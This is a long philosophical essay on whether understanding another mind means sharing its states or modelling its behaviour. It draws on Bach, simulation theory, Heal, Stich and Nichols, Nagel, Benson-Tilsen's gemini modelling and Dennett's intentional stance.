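# Understanding another mind: sharing its states or modelling its behaviour

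## The two views and what each means by understanding

Philosophers ask how anyone can know what others think, feel and intend, and call this the problem of other minds. Psychologists study a related topic, theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. On one view, you understand another mind by entering a state that unfolds as its state does. On the other, you need only a good enough model of its behaviour. The choice between these views hardly matters with close friends, who can do both, but it matters when the two minds are unlike each other, as with people whose brains work differently, AI systems or hypothetical aliens.

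### Bach's statement

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, from 2023, contains a short version of the view that understanding means sharing a state. Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, said that to resonate with a group you need "a quite similar architecture", meaning roughly that your mind has to work the way theirs do. He said people who are wired differently find it hard to resonate with others and so to have empathy. He distinguished empathy from compassion and called empathy "a shared perceptual mental state". He thought people perceive what others feel, though he did not deny that they also infer it.

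Lex Fridman, the host, asked whether empathy really required a similar architecture. Bach conceded that it did not, and said he knew this from his own experience, but added that a person wired differently has to build "something that is like a meta architecture". Such a person must take on the other's architecture to some degree, or find common ground with them. Bach did not say whether the meta architecture lets someone run a different kind of mind inside their own or consists of hard-won knowledge about how the other kind of person behaves. The first would be an indirect route to resonance, while the second would concede much of the rival view.

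His evidence was autobiographical. As a child he could not connect with the people around him, and he found friends only in the ninth grade, at a mathematics school. He remembered playing chess for two hours with a Russian boy, though they shared no language, and feeling that the boy understood what he understood. He said he later built the missing ability through meditation, attention and close relationships. These are memories of feeling understood, and nobody checked whether either boy could have said what the other was thinking. Chess also gives two strangers a common task with fixed rules, and a player learns a good deal about an opponent from the moves alone.

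Bach returned to the idea when Fridman asked him about telepathy, though he took no position on whether telepathy is real. He suggested that people who are physically close pick up signals from each other's whole bodies, and that their nervous systems may then enter a resonance state and begin to share some of their states. He doubted that he could have much empathy for Fridman if they were in different towns.

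Bach applied the same idea to machines when he discussed mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to another medium. He imagined a system so empathetic with you that you and it create a shared state extending beyond your body. You could then move into the larger system, he said, without anyone copying your brain synapse by synapse. He clearly offered this as something to imagine, but he did not label it speculative. He used the words "completely speculative" for another idea, that human bodies might link into a "biological internet" of plants, fungi and other organisms. He called it "just a vague possibility" that a self-improving AI might merge the representations of all complex agents. In the uploading passage, he also said that what makes a person special is the architecture of their perspective, and that observation or interaction can measure it. This fits oddly with the rest of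 the passage, because a defender of behavioural models would say much the same.

### State, resonance and model

Suppose your friend Anna lost her husband in March, and you want to know whether she will come to a birthday dinner in June.

Anna's dynamical state is her present condition together with the rules by which it changes. In February 2026, Bach gave Rutt a similar account in *EP 334 Worldviews*, saying that a state is a set of discernible differences and that state transitions describe how those differences change over time. If *x* is Anna's condition now, *u* is whatever happens to her next, and *f* is the rules, then her condition a moment later is *f*(*x*, *u*). The definition includes the rules because her present condition alone leaves out how she will change. For example, two people can be equally sad this evening, but one will feel better after a night's sleep while the other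 wakes up worse.

Resonance means entering a state that unfolds like another mind's state, through contact with that mind or its words. Suppose you sit with Anna and your own mood drops. When she laughs at a memory, your mood lifts a little, then falls again as hers does. When you mention the dinner, you judge her answer partly by how the thought of a loud table feels to you in that mood. If you were sad about something else that day, your state would briefly match hers, but you wouldn't be resonating with her because your sadness wouldn't come from her.

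People can be in contact without being in the same room. Bach told Rutt that speakers convey a thought by constraining the listener's mental states to a subset of the same models, and that music constrains mental states too. A long letter from Anna might therefore provide some of this contact, which weakens Bach's earlier emphasis on physical closeness. The phrase "unfolds like" is even less precise. Nobody expects your neurons to fire as hers do, but your feelings might resemble hers in their pace, their order or what sets them off. Anyone who claims that two people resonate needs to say which likeness they mean.

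A behavioural model predicts what a mind will do from a record of what it has done, without access to the internal states of the brain or network. You know that Anna has turned down four of the last five invitations, that she says yes to lunches for two, and that other widowed acquaintances began going out again after about half a year. You put the chance of her coming at one in four. You are estimating P(next behaviour | past behaviour, situation), and you don't need to feel anything to do it. The model can even include a quantity you call "grief", as long as you set its value from her behaviour alone. A language model, an AI system trained to predict text, starts from the same kind of material, because it learns from what people have written, without data from their brains.

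Anna's case also shows why the dispute matters, because it is hard for both views. You may have known her for twenty years, but nearly all your evidence dates from before March. Bereavement is a distribution shift, a change that takes a model into cases unlike those you built it from, so her old habits may now mislead you badly. Resonance is difficult too. If you have never lost anyone, you may have no state to enter that would unfold like hers, and you may end up sharing a milder sadness of your own.

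### Physical resonance, rapport and shared states

Scientists and everyone else use "resonance" for several things, which causes confusion. In physics, sympathetic resonance occurs when an outside oscillation matches a frequency at which a system naturally oscillates. *Resonance as a Design Strategy for AI and Social Robots* (2022) explains this with a wine glass. A loudspeaker playing the glass's natural frequency makes it vibrate far more strongly than any other note would, and the glass vibrates in time with the sound. Tapping the glass with a spoon also makes it ring at its natural frequencies, but the glass is not in resonance with the spoon. The paper distinguishes resonance from synchrony, a relation in time between two systems that may have no causal link. For example, two people can have the same heart rate without either affecting the other.

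People also feel rapport, which they describe as "good vibes" or being on someone's wavelength. The same paper defines "the vibe" as the part of an experience that people perceive as shared, and proposes, only as a hypothesis, that it emerges from resonance between people. Yet it groups physical resonance, synchronisation, imitation and the metaphor of resonance under one term, and argues that it is physically accurate to say that we resonate with people and films. This grouping may be useful to robot designers, but it is risky for the question of understanding, because a measured brain rhythm, a warm feeling and a likeness between two minds begin to look like evidence for one another.

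They can easily occur separately. The mourners at Anna's husband's funeral may breathe in step because they are singing the same hymn, whatever each is feeling. A good salesman gets customers to feel rapport with him even though he does not share their state. And you might follow Anna's state closely but feel no rapport with her because you find the evening so unpleasant.

Bach's own use of "resonance" crosses these boundaries. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he drew on neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory, which Bach explained as treating neurons like oscillators that resonate with each other and with things outside the brain. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's talk outline, *Joscha Bach delivers "The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis" at Future Day 2026*, he describes patterns that try to sync with the cadence of what they model. This goes well beyond rapport, but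 it does not commit him to a matching frequency for every mental state that two people might share. From here on, "resonance" means a likeness, brought about by contact, in how two states unfold. The mathematics of synchrony addresses what kind of influence between two systems could produce this likeness.

### Older versions of the dispute

The contrast between perceiving a feeling and working it out is more than a century old. Around 1900 the German philosopher Theodor Lipps explained our knowledge of other minds through *Einfühlung*, or "feeling into". He held that seeing a gesture prompts an impulse to imitate it, the impulse brings a feeling with it, and the observer finds that feeling in the other person. Edith Stein, a student of the philosopher Edmund Husserl, objected in *On the Problem of Empathy* (1917) that someone who empathises does not merge with the other. You grasp the grief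 as Anna's, and you can do so without grieving as she does. Stein thus separated perceiving a state from sharing it, which Bach's phrase "a shared perceptual mental state" conflates. Later philosophers and psychologists mostly debated two other views, theory-theory and simulation. Theory-theory holds that people understand others by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work; *The extended body* (2012) likens this to a scientist forming and testing hypotheses. Simulation means predicting or explaining another mind by running your own mental processes as if you were in its position. Neither corresponds exactly to one of the two views here, because you can simulate Anna alone in your kitchen, without the contact that would keep you in step with her, and a theory of mind usually includes many claims about inner states that are absent from a bare record of behaviour.

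### Three achievements that go by one name

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "understanding" for different achievements.

Prediction is the most straightforward kind of understanding. If you predict that Anna will decline, you find out on the day whether she does. Over many such predictions, you or anyone else can count how often you were right, without settling what went on in your head or hers.

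To explain Anna's behaviour, you also have to know why she declined and what she would have done if things had been different. Crowds may exhaust her, or the restaurant may be the one where she and her husband ate every Friday. Both explanations may fit every refusal so far, and a model that only continues the pattern doesn't need to choose between them. But if you moved the dinner to your flat, still with twelve guests, she would probably decline if crowds were the reason and might come if the restaurant was. Someone who can explain her behaviour predicts this new case correctly because they know her actual reason for declining.

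Knowing what her experience is like is different from predicting or explaining her behaviour. You might predict the refusal, explain it correctly and still have no idea what it is like for her to come home to the empty flat. A man widowed the year before may know that feeling very well but wrongly expect her to accept the dinner invitation, because he wanted company in his first months and she does not.

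Success at predicting someone's behaviour, explaining it, or knowing their experience is weak evidence of success at the other two. An experiment that asks people, or a computer program, to guess what someone will do next tests prediction. To test explanation, the experimenter has to change something and see whether the guesses change correctly. There is no agreed test for knowing someone's experience, since a person's report of how they feel is itself behaviour that a model could learn to predict. Bach described empathy as perceiving what other people feel, which is closest to knowing their experience, but an empathic person may not be better at prediction. A defender of behavioural models can argue that they are enough for prediction and explanation without claiming anything about experience.

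### Three claims inside the resonance view

The view that understanding requires a shared state also contains several claims, and they do not stand or fall together. I will call... 

them the identity claim, the human-method claim and the fragility claim.

The identity claim is that understanding consists in resonance, so without a shared state there is only skilled guessing. A single clear case of understanding without resonance would refute it. Such cases are common if correct prediction counts as understanding, but the claim is somewhat plausible if understanding means knowing what an experience is like. Bach's remark that empathy is "not just" inference is a weaker claim. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* comes closer to the identity claim, describing social understanding as a process in which two embodied agents interact and coordinate, and rejecting the picture of one person deciphering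 or simulating the other. But coordination does not require likeness, since two people carrying a sofa downstairs coordinate by doing different things at each end.

The human-method claim is that people in fact understand one another through resonance, even if other methods are possible. It can be true even if the identity claim is false, just as most people find their way by sight although finding your way does not consist in seeing. Stolk, Verhagen and Toni defend a similar claim in *Conceptual Alignment*. They point out that infants and tourists communicate successfully without signals whose meaning both sides already know, and argue that communicators reach mutual understanding by using the same computational procedures in the same neuronal substrate. Even if they are right, that would not show that resonance explains the understanding, because two people who each applied the same theory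 of the other, using the same brain regions, would also fit this description.

The fragility claim is that understanding without resonance works in familiar cases and fails in unfamiliar ones. Someone could give up both other claims and keep this one. It is also the easiest to test, since failures should appear in unfamiliar cases. It is hard to find an author who defends it in these terms. Bach told Rutt that analytical reasoning is "very brittle" because its concepts capture only a few features at low resolution, but he was speaking of reasoning in general. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of a partner who looks perfect on reflection while something still feels off. That example contrasts intuition with explicit reasoning, but an intuition may itself be a behavioural model that someone has learned from many past cases without being able to say how.

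The nearest published argument concerns autism. In *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, Livingston and Happé (2017) use "compensation" for the processes that improve a person's outward behaviour despite a persisting cognitive difficulty, and they distinguish shallow from deep compensation. They predict that an autistic person with shallow compensation may do well in a structured assessment and solve explicit theory-of-mind problems by logic, but struggle in everyday situations where social cues are ambiguous and fast. Because shallow compensation takes effort, it should also break down under stress. A person with deep compensation should manage everyday situations as well, though perhaps more slowly.

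Livingston and Happé say that these predictions need testing. The strongest support for the predictions comes from some adults with dyslexia who have learned to read well by relying on the look of words and on context, but still fall behind other readers under time pressure or in heavy background noise. *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, a qualitative study from 2019, found both kinds of strategy among people with and without autism and linked the shallow ones to the negative consequences of compensating. It could not establish what causes the difference.

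A memorised social rule seems to support the fragility claim, since it looks like a crude behavioural model and fails when the situation changes. The deep form of compensation suggests otherwise. *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism* gives the example of using complex mental algorithms to predict other people's thoughts and feelings, and compares this to a visually impaired person navigating by echolocation. Echolocation builds a spatial picture by another route, whereas a white stick gets round the impairment. As described, the strategy doesn't require sharing the other person's state, yet the researchers expect it to work flexibly across contexts. If they are right, modelling fails in unfamiliar cases because the model is thin, and a fair test of the fragility claim has to compare people who share a state with people who have a rich model of it.

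## Arguments that understanding requires sharing the other's state

Simulation theorists hold that a rich model of another person comes mostly from your own mind. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal started the modern debate with papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989. All three philosophers wanted to show that people do not understand each other mainly by applying a theory. None of them was defending resonance, which requires contact. But if they are right, a mind that works very differently from yours will be hard to understand however long you watch it, and Bach drew much the same conclusion from his childhood.

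### Running your own mind on someone else's inputs

Suppose your friend Ben has a job offer in another city, and you want to know whether he will take it. Goldman's suggestion is that you pretend to have Ben's beliefs and desires, let your own decision-making run on them, and attribute the result to Ben instead of acting on it. Laid out as an argument:

1. You have mental machinery that turns your beliefs and desires into decisions.
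2. That machinery also runs on beliefs and desires you only pretend to have, and you can stop the resulting decision from turning into action.
3. Ben's machinery works much like yours.
4. So if you pretend to have Ben's beliefs and desires, you will tend to reach his decision, even if you know nothing about how people decide.

Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, call this off-line simulation and explain why it was a radical proposal. Cognitive scientists usually explain an ability by a body of information, such as a folk physics for predicting where a ball will land. Goldman proposed that people predict decisions with their own decision-making machinery rather than with information about decisions. Nichols and colleagues doubt that people predict behaviour this way, but they grant that the idea makes evolutionary sense, because old organs often take on new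 functions. The black heron, for example, uses its wings both to fly and to shade the water, which helps it see fish.

The argument shows at most that people could predict each other by simulation. Stich and Nichols (1997) made clear in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* that whether they do depends heavily on the premise about pretend inputs. To find out how an optical illusion will look to a friend, you can look at it yourself, and to find out what someone will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, you can add them up. In these cases you put yourself in the other person's actual situation, and nobody disputes that this works. But you can't do this for a woman who has just learned that her house burned down. For her you need pretend beliefs and desires, and your success with real inputs is no evidence that your mind works properly with pretend ones. Resonance is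 closer to the undisputed method, because an evening with Anna actually lowers your mood, though it doesn't put you in her situation.

Gordon, who disliked talk of machinery, gives the example of a hiker who cannot understand why his companion is so frightened until he sees the grizzly bear himself. People mostly respond to their surroundings and seldom to facts about their own minds, and the companion is afraid because of the bear. You respond to an imagined bear somewhat as you would to a real one. So if you can imagine being your companion in his situation, you can anticipate him without a theory, and without noticing your own reaction and inferring that his will be the same. But imagining his situation can require knowledge that imagination doesn't supply. If your companion is a zookeeper who raised this bear from a cub, you have to know that before you can imagine the scene as he sees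 it.

### Heal on thinking about the same subject

In *Replication and Functionalism*, first published in 1986, Heal (2003) contrasts two strategies for understanding people. On the functional strategy, you observe what people do and guess at how they work inside, as you would with stars or clouds. This is close to building a behavioural model. Heal finds it much more plausible that people use the other strategy, which she calls replicative.

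Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that simulation, as Goldman describes it, counts as using a tacit theory. She asks us to imagine unhooking our own hearts and using them to predict other people's. To predict the heart rate of a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, you would give your heart the right inputs and get 120 beats a minute. This looks like simulation, but it also meets the philosophical criterion for using a tacit theory. Philosophers credit a person with a tacit theory, one she uses without being able to state it, if something inside her plays the causal role that corresponds to each statement of the theory. The heart's size and the resilience of its muscle play these roles, so your heart counts as a tacit theory of hearts. By the same reasoning, an unhooked mind counts as a tacit theory of minds.

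The resonance view may face this problem too. If you enter a state like Anna's and use it to predict her, your state is a model of hers. The two views would then disagree only about where a good model comes from, since nothing carries more information about a type of object than another object of that type.

Heal avoided this problem by making a claim about people's abilities, not about the mechanisms behind them. As Heal describes the view, a theory-theorist treats thoughts about bank rates as a separate subject from bank rates, just as babies are a separate subject. You could therefore, in principle, master the subject of thoughts about bank rates while knowing nothing about bank rates. Heal denies this, because you have to think about bank rates to work out what a banker will conclude about them. She compares this with wondering what would happen if it rained. You use the same ability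 you use to judge that it is raining, with some extra sophistication, and nobody has separate theories of actual and possible rain.

Why couldn't you have a theory of Ben's thoughts that did the work instead? Suppose Ben is organising a dinner, and at noon he hears that a pipe has burst in the restaurant's kitchen. You can see at once that he will conclude the dinner is probably off and start ringing the guests. You can also see that he won't spend the afternoon concluding that the chairs are still wooden. A theory that gave you these predictions would have to cover what burst pipes do, what cooks need and how quickly a plumber comes on a Saturday. If Ben also believed that the restaurant had a second kitchen, your prediction would change, and you could go on adding such beliefs for ever. Researchers in artificial intelligence met this difficulty as the frame problem, the problem of specifying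 which of countless facts matter when something changes. Heal's argument, reconstructed, is:

1. What someone concludes depends on what her beliefs are about, and can depend on anything else she believes.
2. So a theory that predicted her particular conclusions would have to specify what is relevant to what, on every subject she can think about.
3. Nobody could hold such a theory.
4. Yet people regularly predict one another's particular conclusions.
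5. People can tell what is relevant to a subject by thinking about it themselves.
6. So they predict another person's conclusions by thinking about the same subject.

Heal concedes a good deal to theory-theorists. She accepts that people may well know general truths, such as that beliefs and desires together lead to action. In her view, however, theory is not enough to work out what particular beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire. She adds that theory-theorists must suppose small children have already solved, without knowing it, problems that people fail to solve when they try to write the solutions down.

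Most of the argument is persuasive, but it depends on the claim that nobody could hold such a theory, which Heal says she does not try to establish. The frame problem shows that nobody has managed to state the theory, which does not prove that nobody could have one. Language models now handle many everyday questions like the one about Ben's pipe, though no engineer wrote down what is relevant to what. Heal could reply that a language model learned about pipes and dinners along with what people say about them, so it too predicts Ben by drawing on the subject he is thinking about. That reply would save her conclusion but also show how little it requires, since a system could think about the same subject as Ben without being built like him or going through anything like his afternoon.

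Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, gave a different argument against the conclusion. Heal had claimed that understanding others' thoughts requires, in the usual and central cases, "co-cognition", her term for thinking about the same subject as they do. Nichols and Stich imagine Pam, who belongs to an exotic New Age religion, and Jack, an atheist to whom its vocabulary means nothing. Jack learns that Pam believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", but he cannot tell whether she also thinks Sam will lose it. Someone then tells him more of her beliefs, including which spirits can protect Sam, why they no longer can, and that hostile bekongs succeed against the unprotected. Jack now infers, probably correctly, that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear. The added information about Pam lets him do this even though he still does not understand what a bekong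 is.

Heal could answer that Jack still shares Pam's logic. So Nichols and Stich added Cam, from another sect, who uses two logical symbols that Jack has never seen. Jack learns only the rule that when members of the sect have believed a sentence of the form "p \* q" for more than three days, they come to believe "%q". If Cam has held such a belief for weeks, Jack can use this simple behavioural model to predict the next one while understanding nothing in it.

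The example refutes the claim that co-cognition is strictly necessary, but it also shows why Heal thought co-cognition was important. Jack's rule covers a single step. If Cam reads a letter from a former believer and starts to have doubts, Jack won't know which sentence Cam will stop accepting first, whereas a fellow member might. Jack could ask for more rules, but he would need someone to supply one for every new turn in Cam's thinking, which is the situation Heal described. Nichols and Stich accept that ordinary life would be very difficult without co-cognition, and they consider this obvious and say that nobody ever denied it.

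Nichols and Stich also corrected Heal on why co-cognition succeeds. Heal held that people's thoughts roughly follow the way things are, so two people thinking about the same thing will reach similar conclusions. Nichols and Stich replied that shared assumptions are enough, since Pam and a fellow believer can predict each other very well even if their religion is entirely false. But the example does not rule out truth as a guide. An alien engineer and a human one might share no assumptions about religion or family and still agree about whether a bridge will hold, because the bridge constrains them both. On subjects like that, if Heal is right, you could predict a mind quite unlike your own.

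### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols's best-known objection to simulation concerns the mistakes people make when predicting others. If you use your own mind as the model, you don't need to know about its quirks, because the model has them too, whereas if you predict by theory, you will miss any quirk the theory leaves out. You can therefore find out which method people use by testing whether they predict a quirk that most people have but few know about.

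Stich and Nichols's main example comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who sold people lottery tickets in 1975 and later offered to buy them back. People who had chosen their own ticket asked for significantly more than people who had simply received one, although choosing a ticket does not improve its chances. Other researchers later made two videotapes of a similar sale, identical except that the buyer chose his ticket in one and was handed it in the other. Each viewer saw one tape and predicted what the buyer would ask for his ticket. Viewers who saw him choose did not predict a higher price. If they had made their prediction by imagining that they had chosen the ticket themselves, their own tendency to overvalue chosen tickets should have led them to predict a higher price. Stich and Nichols infer that the viewers relied on a folk theory that does not include this effect.

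They note that a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues questioned whether Langer's result can be replicated. If people don't really overvalue tickets they chose, the viewers were right and the example proves nothing. A 1995 study by Loewenstein and Adler avoids this problem. They asked people to examine an engraved mug, imagine owning it, and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Shortly afterwards, the experimenters gave them an identical mug and offered to buy it back, and people wanted more than they had predicted. Since people were predicting their own behaviour, a difference between two minds cannot explain the error.

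Heal considered whether some other belief might have interfered with the simulation. You might start with the wrong inputs, or simulate properly and then overrule the result because a friend told you something else. Stich and Nichols agreed that this can happen, but they could think of no belief that would have misled everyone about the tickets or the mugs, and Heal also thought this explanation unlikely. Her main reply was that simulation covers only thoughts that follow intelligibly from one another. Owning a mug does not make it a better mug, so nobody who thinks about the mug will find a reason to charge more for it. This reply fits her version of simulation, in which you predict people by thinking about what they are thinking about, and so would miss influences on them that are not reasons.

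Stich and Nichols replied that they suspected Heal of counting a reaction as intelligible whenever people manage to predict it. They took a case from Kahneman and Tversky in which two men share a limousine and reach the airport half an hour late for different flights. Mr Crane's plane left on time, while Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. Asked who is more upset, 96% of people said Mr Tees, and they are probably right. But neither man could have done anything about it, and it is hard to see why Mr Tees has better reason to be upset. If his reaction is intelligible, the lottery player's attachment to his ticket ought to be as well.

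A simulation theorist can explain mistaken predictions by saying that some mental processes respond to pretend inputs and others only to real ones, and that researchers have to find out which are which. This repair works, but it makes the theory much harder to test. Its defenders can now explain any mistake after the fact, just as theory-theorists can by saying that the folk theory is incomplete. Stich and Nichols suggested studying people with damaged decision-making instead. If someone makes bizarre decisions but predicts other people's decisions normally, she is probably not using her own decision-making to predict theirs.

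The mug results may give some support to the view that understanding requires sharing the other's state. People who imagined owning a mug mispredicted the price they would ask once they owned one. Perhaps they erred because they were only imagining, and a person has to be in a state to know where it leads. An experimenter could test this by asking people who already own a mug what other new owners will charge.

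Rebecca Saxe, a cognitive neuroscientist, renewed the objection in *Against Simulation* (2005), directing it at theories framed in terms of "resonating" with other minds. She pointed out that people sometimes expect biases that others do not have. For example, they expect others to claim credit and avoid blame more selfishly than they really do. The repair, that pretend inputs can't reach some processes, explains why a prediction leaves out a real bias, but not why it includes one that nobody has. A simulation theorist has to say that a cynical belief about people affected the prediction before or after the simulation, which means the prediction depends partly on a theory.

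Other mistakes favour neither side as clearly. If you assume that Ben knows something because you know it, you seem to be using your mind as a stand-in for his. But Stich and Nichols observed that anyone who predicts people by theory also has to fill gaps in her information, and the obvious way is to assume that others share her beliefs. They also described mixed accounts, in which you simulate what someone will come to believe and then use a theory to predict what he will do. The errors fit a mixed account better than they fit pure simulation.

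### Nagel's bat

Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is about knowing what another creature's experience is like. He chose bats because few people doubt that bats have experiences, and because echolocation, their main way of perceiving, resembles none of our senses.

Nagel argued that imagination can draw only on your own experience. If you imagine flying around at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic, you learn at best what it would be like for you to behave as a bat does. Science does not seem to help, because scientists become more objective by leaving particular points of view behind, and an experience has its character only from a point of view. Motyka (2015), in *Poznawanie innych umysłów z perspektywy neurofenomenologicznej teorii rezonansu reprezentacji umysłowych*, quotes Nagel's conclusion that you have to take up the bat's point of view even to form a conception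 of what it is like to be a bat, and that if you can do so only partly, your conception will be partial too.

Nagel's argument is the strongest support for the claim that understanding consists in sharing a state, but he did not go quite that far. The point about imagination allows for degrees, since people can extend and recombine what they have felt. Experiments on people who understand states they have never had can show how much this lets them understand. The point about science applies to the kind of description that scientists now give. Nagel thought that a new kind might be possible, which he called an objective phenomenology. It would describe experiences in terms that a creature incapable of having them could understand, without relying on empathy or imagination. He suggested that one might explain something of the structure of seeing to a person blind from birth, although the explanation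 would leave something out.

Motyka responds to Nagel's challenge by distinguishing three ways of knowing a mind, which are describing it, becoming it, and having experiences that match its own. J. J. C. Smart had pointed out that you can't become a dogfish and remain human. If you did become one, you would have exchanged one point of view for another, and nobody would have come to understand a dogfish. Motyka prefers matching experiences, which he hopes to specify by finding laws that connect brain states with what people feel. He assumes that two identical systems would have identical experiences, but admits that nobody can confirm this at present.

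Motyka also raises a difficulty for his own approach. He thinks that even if surgeons built a bat's echolocation structures into your brain, you probably still wouldn't have the bat's sensations, because the new structures would be interacting with the rest of a human nervous system. If he is right, you can't take on one state of a very different mind without taking on the rest. The more of the bat's mind you take on, the closer you come to Smart's problem.

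In *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), the philosopher Kathleen Akins replied to Nagel by examining what neuroscientists knew about how a bat's brain processes echoes. A bat's sonar has a short range, and its auditory system is closely tuned to the few features of an echo that help it catch insects. These details are evidence against the natural idea that a bat must experience something like a visual scene made of sound. Akins objected that Nagel had decided what neuroscience would leave out before looking at what it contained, though she did not claim to know what being a bat is like. Her reply challenges the view that facts about the brain tell us nothing about a bat's point of view, but it does not answer Nagel's more modest claim, since a reader could follow every detail and still wonder how an echo feels to the bat.

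### Gemini modelling and alien minds

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, reached a position close to Heal's by a different route. Alice usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. Today she doesn't get out a bowl at first, but then she notices green bananas on the counter, fetches a bowl and milk, and takes a box of Cheerios from the cupboard. You can work out that Alice thought the Cheerios had run out, saw from the bananas that Bob had been shopping, and concluded that he had bought more. You can also work out where a tree will fall when you cut it down, but you do that from its shape and weight, without putting anything of the tree's into yourself.

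When you think about Alice's belief that there are Cheerios in the cupboard, you have in your own mind what she has in hers, because you grasp the same proposition. Benson-Tilsen calls modelling something by having another instance of it "gemini modelling", after the twins. Your instance is a twin of Alice's because it can unfold in your mind as fully and naturally as hers does in her mind. For both of you, the belief implies that breakfast is possible and that opening the cupboard would show whether the belief is true. Your idea of the tree's weight doesn't unfold as the weight itself does, since it doesn't press on any roots.

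He distinguishes this from empathic modelling, in which you adjust yourself to resemble another person until you would behave as she does. When you do an impression of a silly friend, you make yourself sillier, but you may not have any of her beliefs in mind. In practice the two go together when people model people, because you work out what a belief implies by using your own capacity to reason and act. Both differ from resonance. For example, you can twin Alice's belief from a written account of her morning without sharing her relief at seeing the bananas.

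Gemini modelling seems to be a matter of degree, which makes the contrast with the tree less sharp. Benson-Tilsen accepts that cutting down a similar tree nearby and watching where it falls is also gemini modelling, and that a much better model of the tree would blur the distinction. Heal's example of the unhooked heart raised the same problem for Goldman. Beliefs are easy to twin partly because they have the same few connections in everyone who holds them.

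Benson-Tilsen then considers a mind that lacks the mental processes humans share, specifically an AI as capable as a person but built differently inside. The implications of a belief or goal depend on the context that the rest of the mind supplies. Humans supply similar contexts for one another's beliefs and goals, mostly in ways nobody can spell out. An alien mind supplies a different context, so even if you find something in it that looks like a goal, you can't twin it to see where it leads. You could try to understand the alien processes explicitly, but nobody has managed that even for the human ones. That leaves what he calls black-box understanding, a familiarity with how the mind has behaved so far, which tends to be shallow. The regularities you relied on stop holding when the mind starts to apply its abilities in a new setting, and a powerful mind will probably go through many such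 changes.

This is the most direct argument for the fragility claim. Benson-Tilsen offers it tentatively and names the cases where it would not apply. Familiarity may be enough as long as the setting stays the same. Some behaviour, as in proof, negotiation or law, may also follow from constraints that bind any competent mind, whatever goes on inside it. The alien engineer and the bridge would be an example.

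The argument's first step is plausible, and Cam's symbols illustrate it, because Jack has the sentences without the context that gives them their point. But the context need not be entirely alien. You might have a belief that matches an alien's belief that the bridge is out, but have nothing that matches its reason for caring.

The step from behaviour to shallowness is less secure, because Benson-Tilsen does not show that a model built from behaviour must stay shallow however much behaviour goes into it. Livingston and Happé's deep compensation would be a counterexample if it works as they expect, though the people who use it are still modelling other humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against empathy as a method instead supports using explicit models for minds unlike ours.

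Having the same processes as another mind also doesn't guarantee that you can predict how they will work in a new setting. The people in the mug study were predicting themselves, and the only change was from imagining a mug to owning one, yet they got it wrong. Benson-Tilsen says that a shared process helps once it is active in the new context. That fits their change of price, but by then they had nothing left to predict. To predict another mind in advance, you need your own process to run correctly on a situation you are only imagining, which is the premise that Stich and Nichols questioned in Goldman's argument.

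### How far each argument reaches

Goldman's and Gordon's arguments support using simulation to predict what a person will do, but they support using it to explain the person's behaviour only if you start from their real reasons. For example, you can rerun your simulation of Anna with the dinner moved to your flat, but if you wrongly suppose that she dreads the restaurant, you will wrongly expect her to come.

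Heal's argument also covers explanation, but only explanation by reasons. Thinking through the burst pipe shows you why Ben rings his guests and what he would have done if there had been a second kitchen. It won't show you why he asks such a high price for a mug. If Benson-Tilsen's argument is right, you can predict and explain another mind even in unfamiliar settings, but only in what it has in common with yours. He supports the argument with reasoning alone. Neither argument covers experience, since you can share Alice's belief about the cupboard without knowing how her mornings feel.

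Nagel's argument concerns only experience, so it gives no reason to expect that someone who has never experienced an echo as a bat does will be worse at predicting where the bat will fly.

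## Arguments that a model of behaviour is enough, and what behaviour leaves open

A biologist who wants to predict where a bat will fly usually asks what the bat is after. If the bat wants a moth and hears it turn left, the biologist predicts that the bat will turn left too. Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that to have beliefs and desires is to be predictable in this way. If he is right, a model that predicts a mind's behaviour well enough captures everything about its beliefs, so you can know what it believes without sharing its state.

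### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will work as designed. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but you would need physics again if the clock were filled with liquid helium and could no longer work as designed. From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn. You then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, you can predict that Ben will ring his guests, because he has heard about the burst pipe and doesn't want them to make a wasted journey.

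Dennett imagined a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, repeating the caller's news that he will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating how the car will brake at a junction five miles away, along with many other events. Dennett thought the Martian also misses something real, because countless different movements of throats and fingers would have led to the same dinner.

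For Dennett, a "true believer" is anything whose behaviour you can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance, that is, by treating it as having beliefs and desires. This seems to include even a lectern, which stays put just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. With people, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict their behaviour. Although you can choose whether to adopt the stance, its predictive success is an objective matter.

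Dennett thought that what is inside a believer matters. A simple thermostat would work just as well attached to a water tank instead of a boiler, so its states are hardly about heat at all. If you gave it eyes to see people shivering, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition would make its insides more complicated and tie them more closely to heating a room. Dennett concluded that anything predictable across many situations must have a richly organised interior, though that interior needn't resemble yours.

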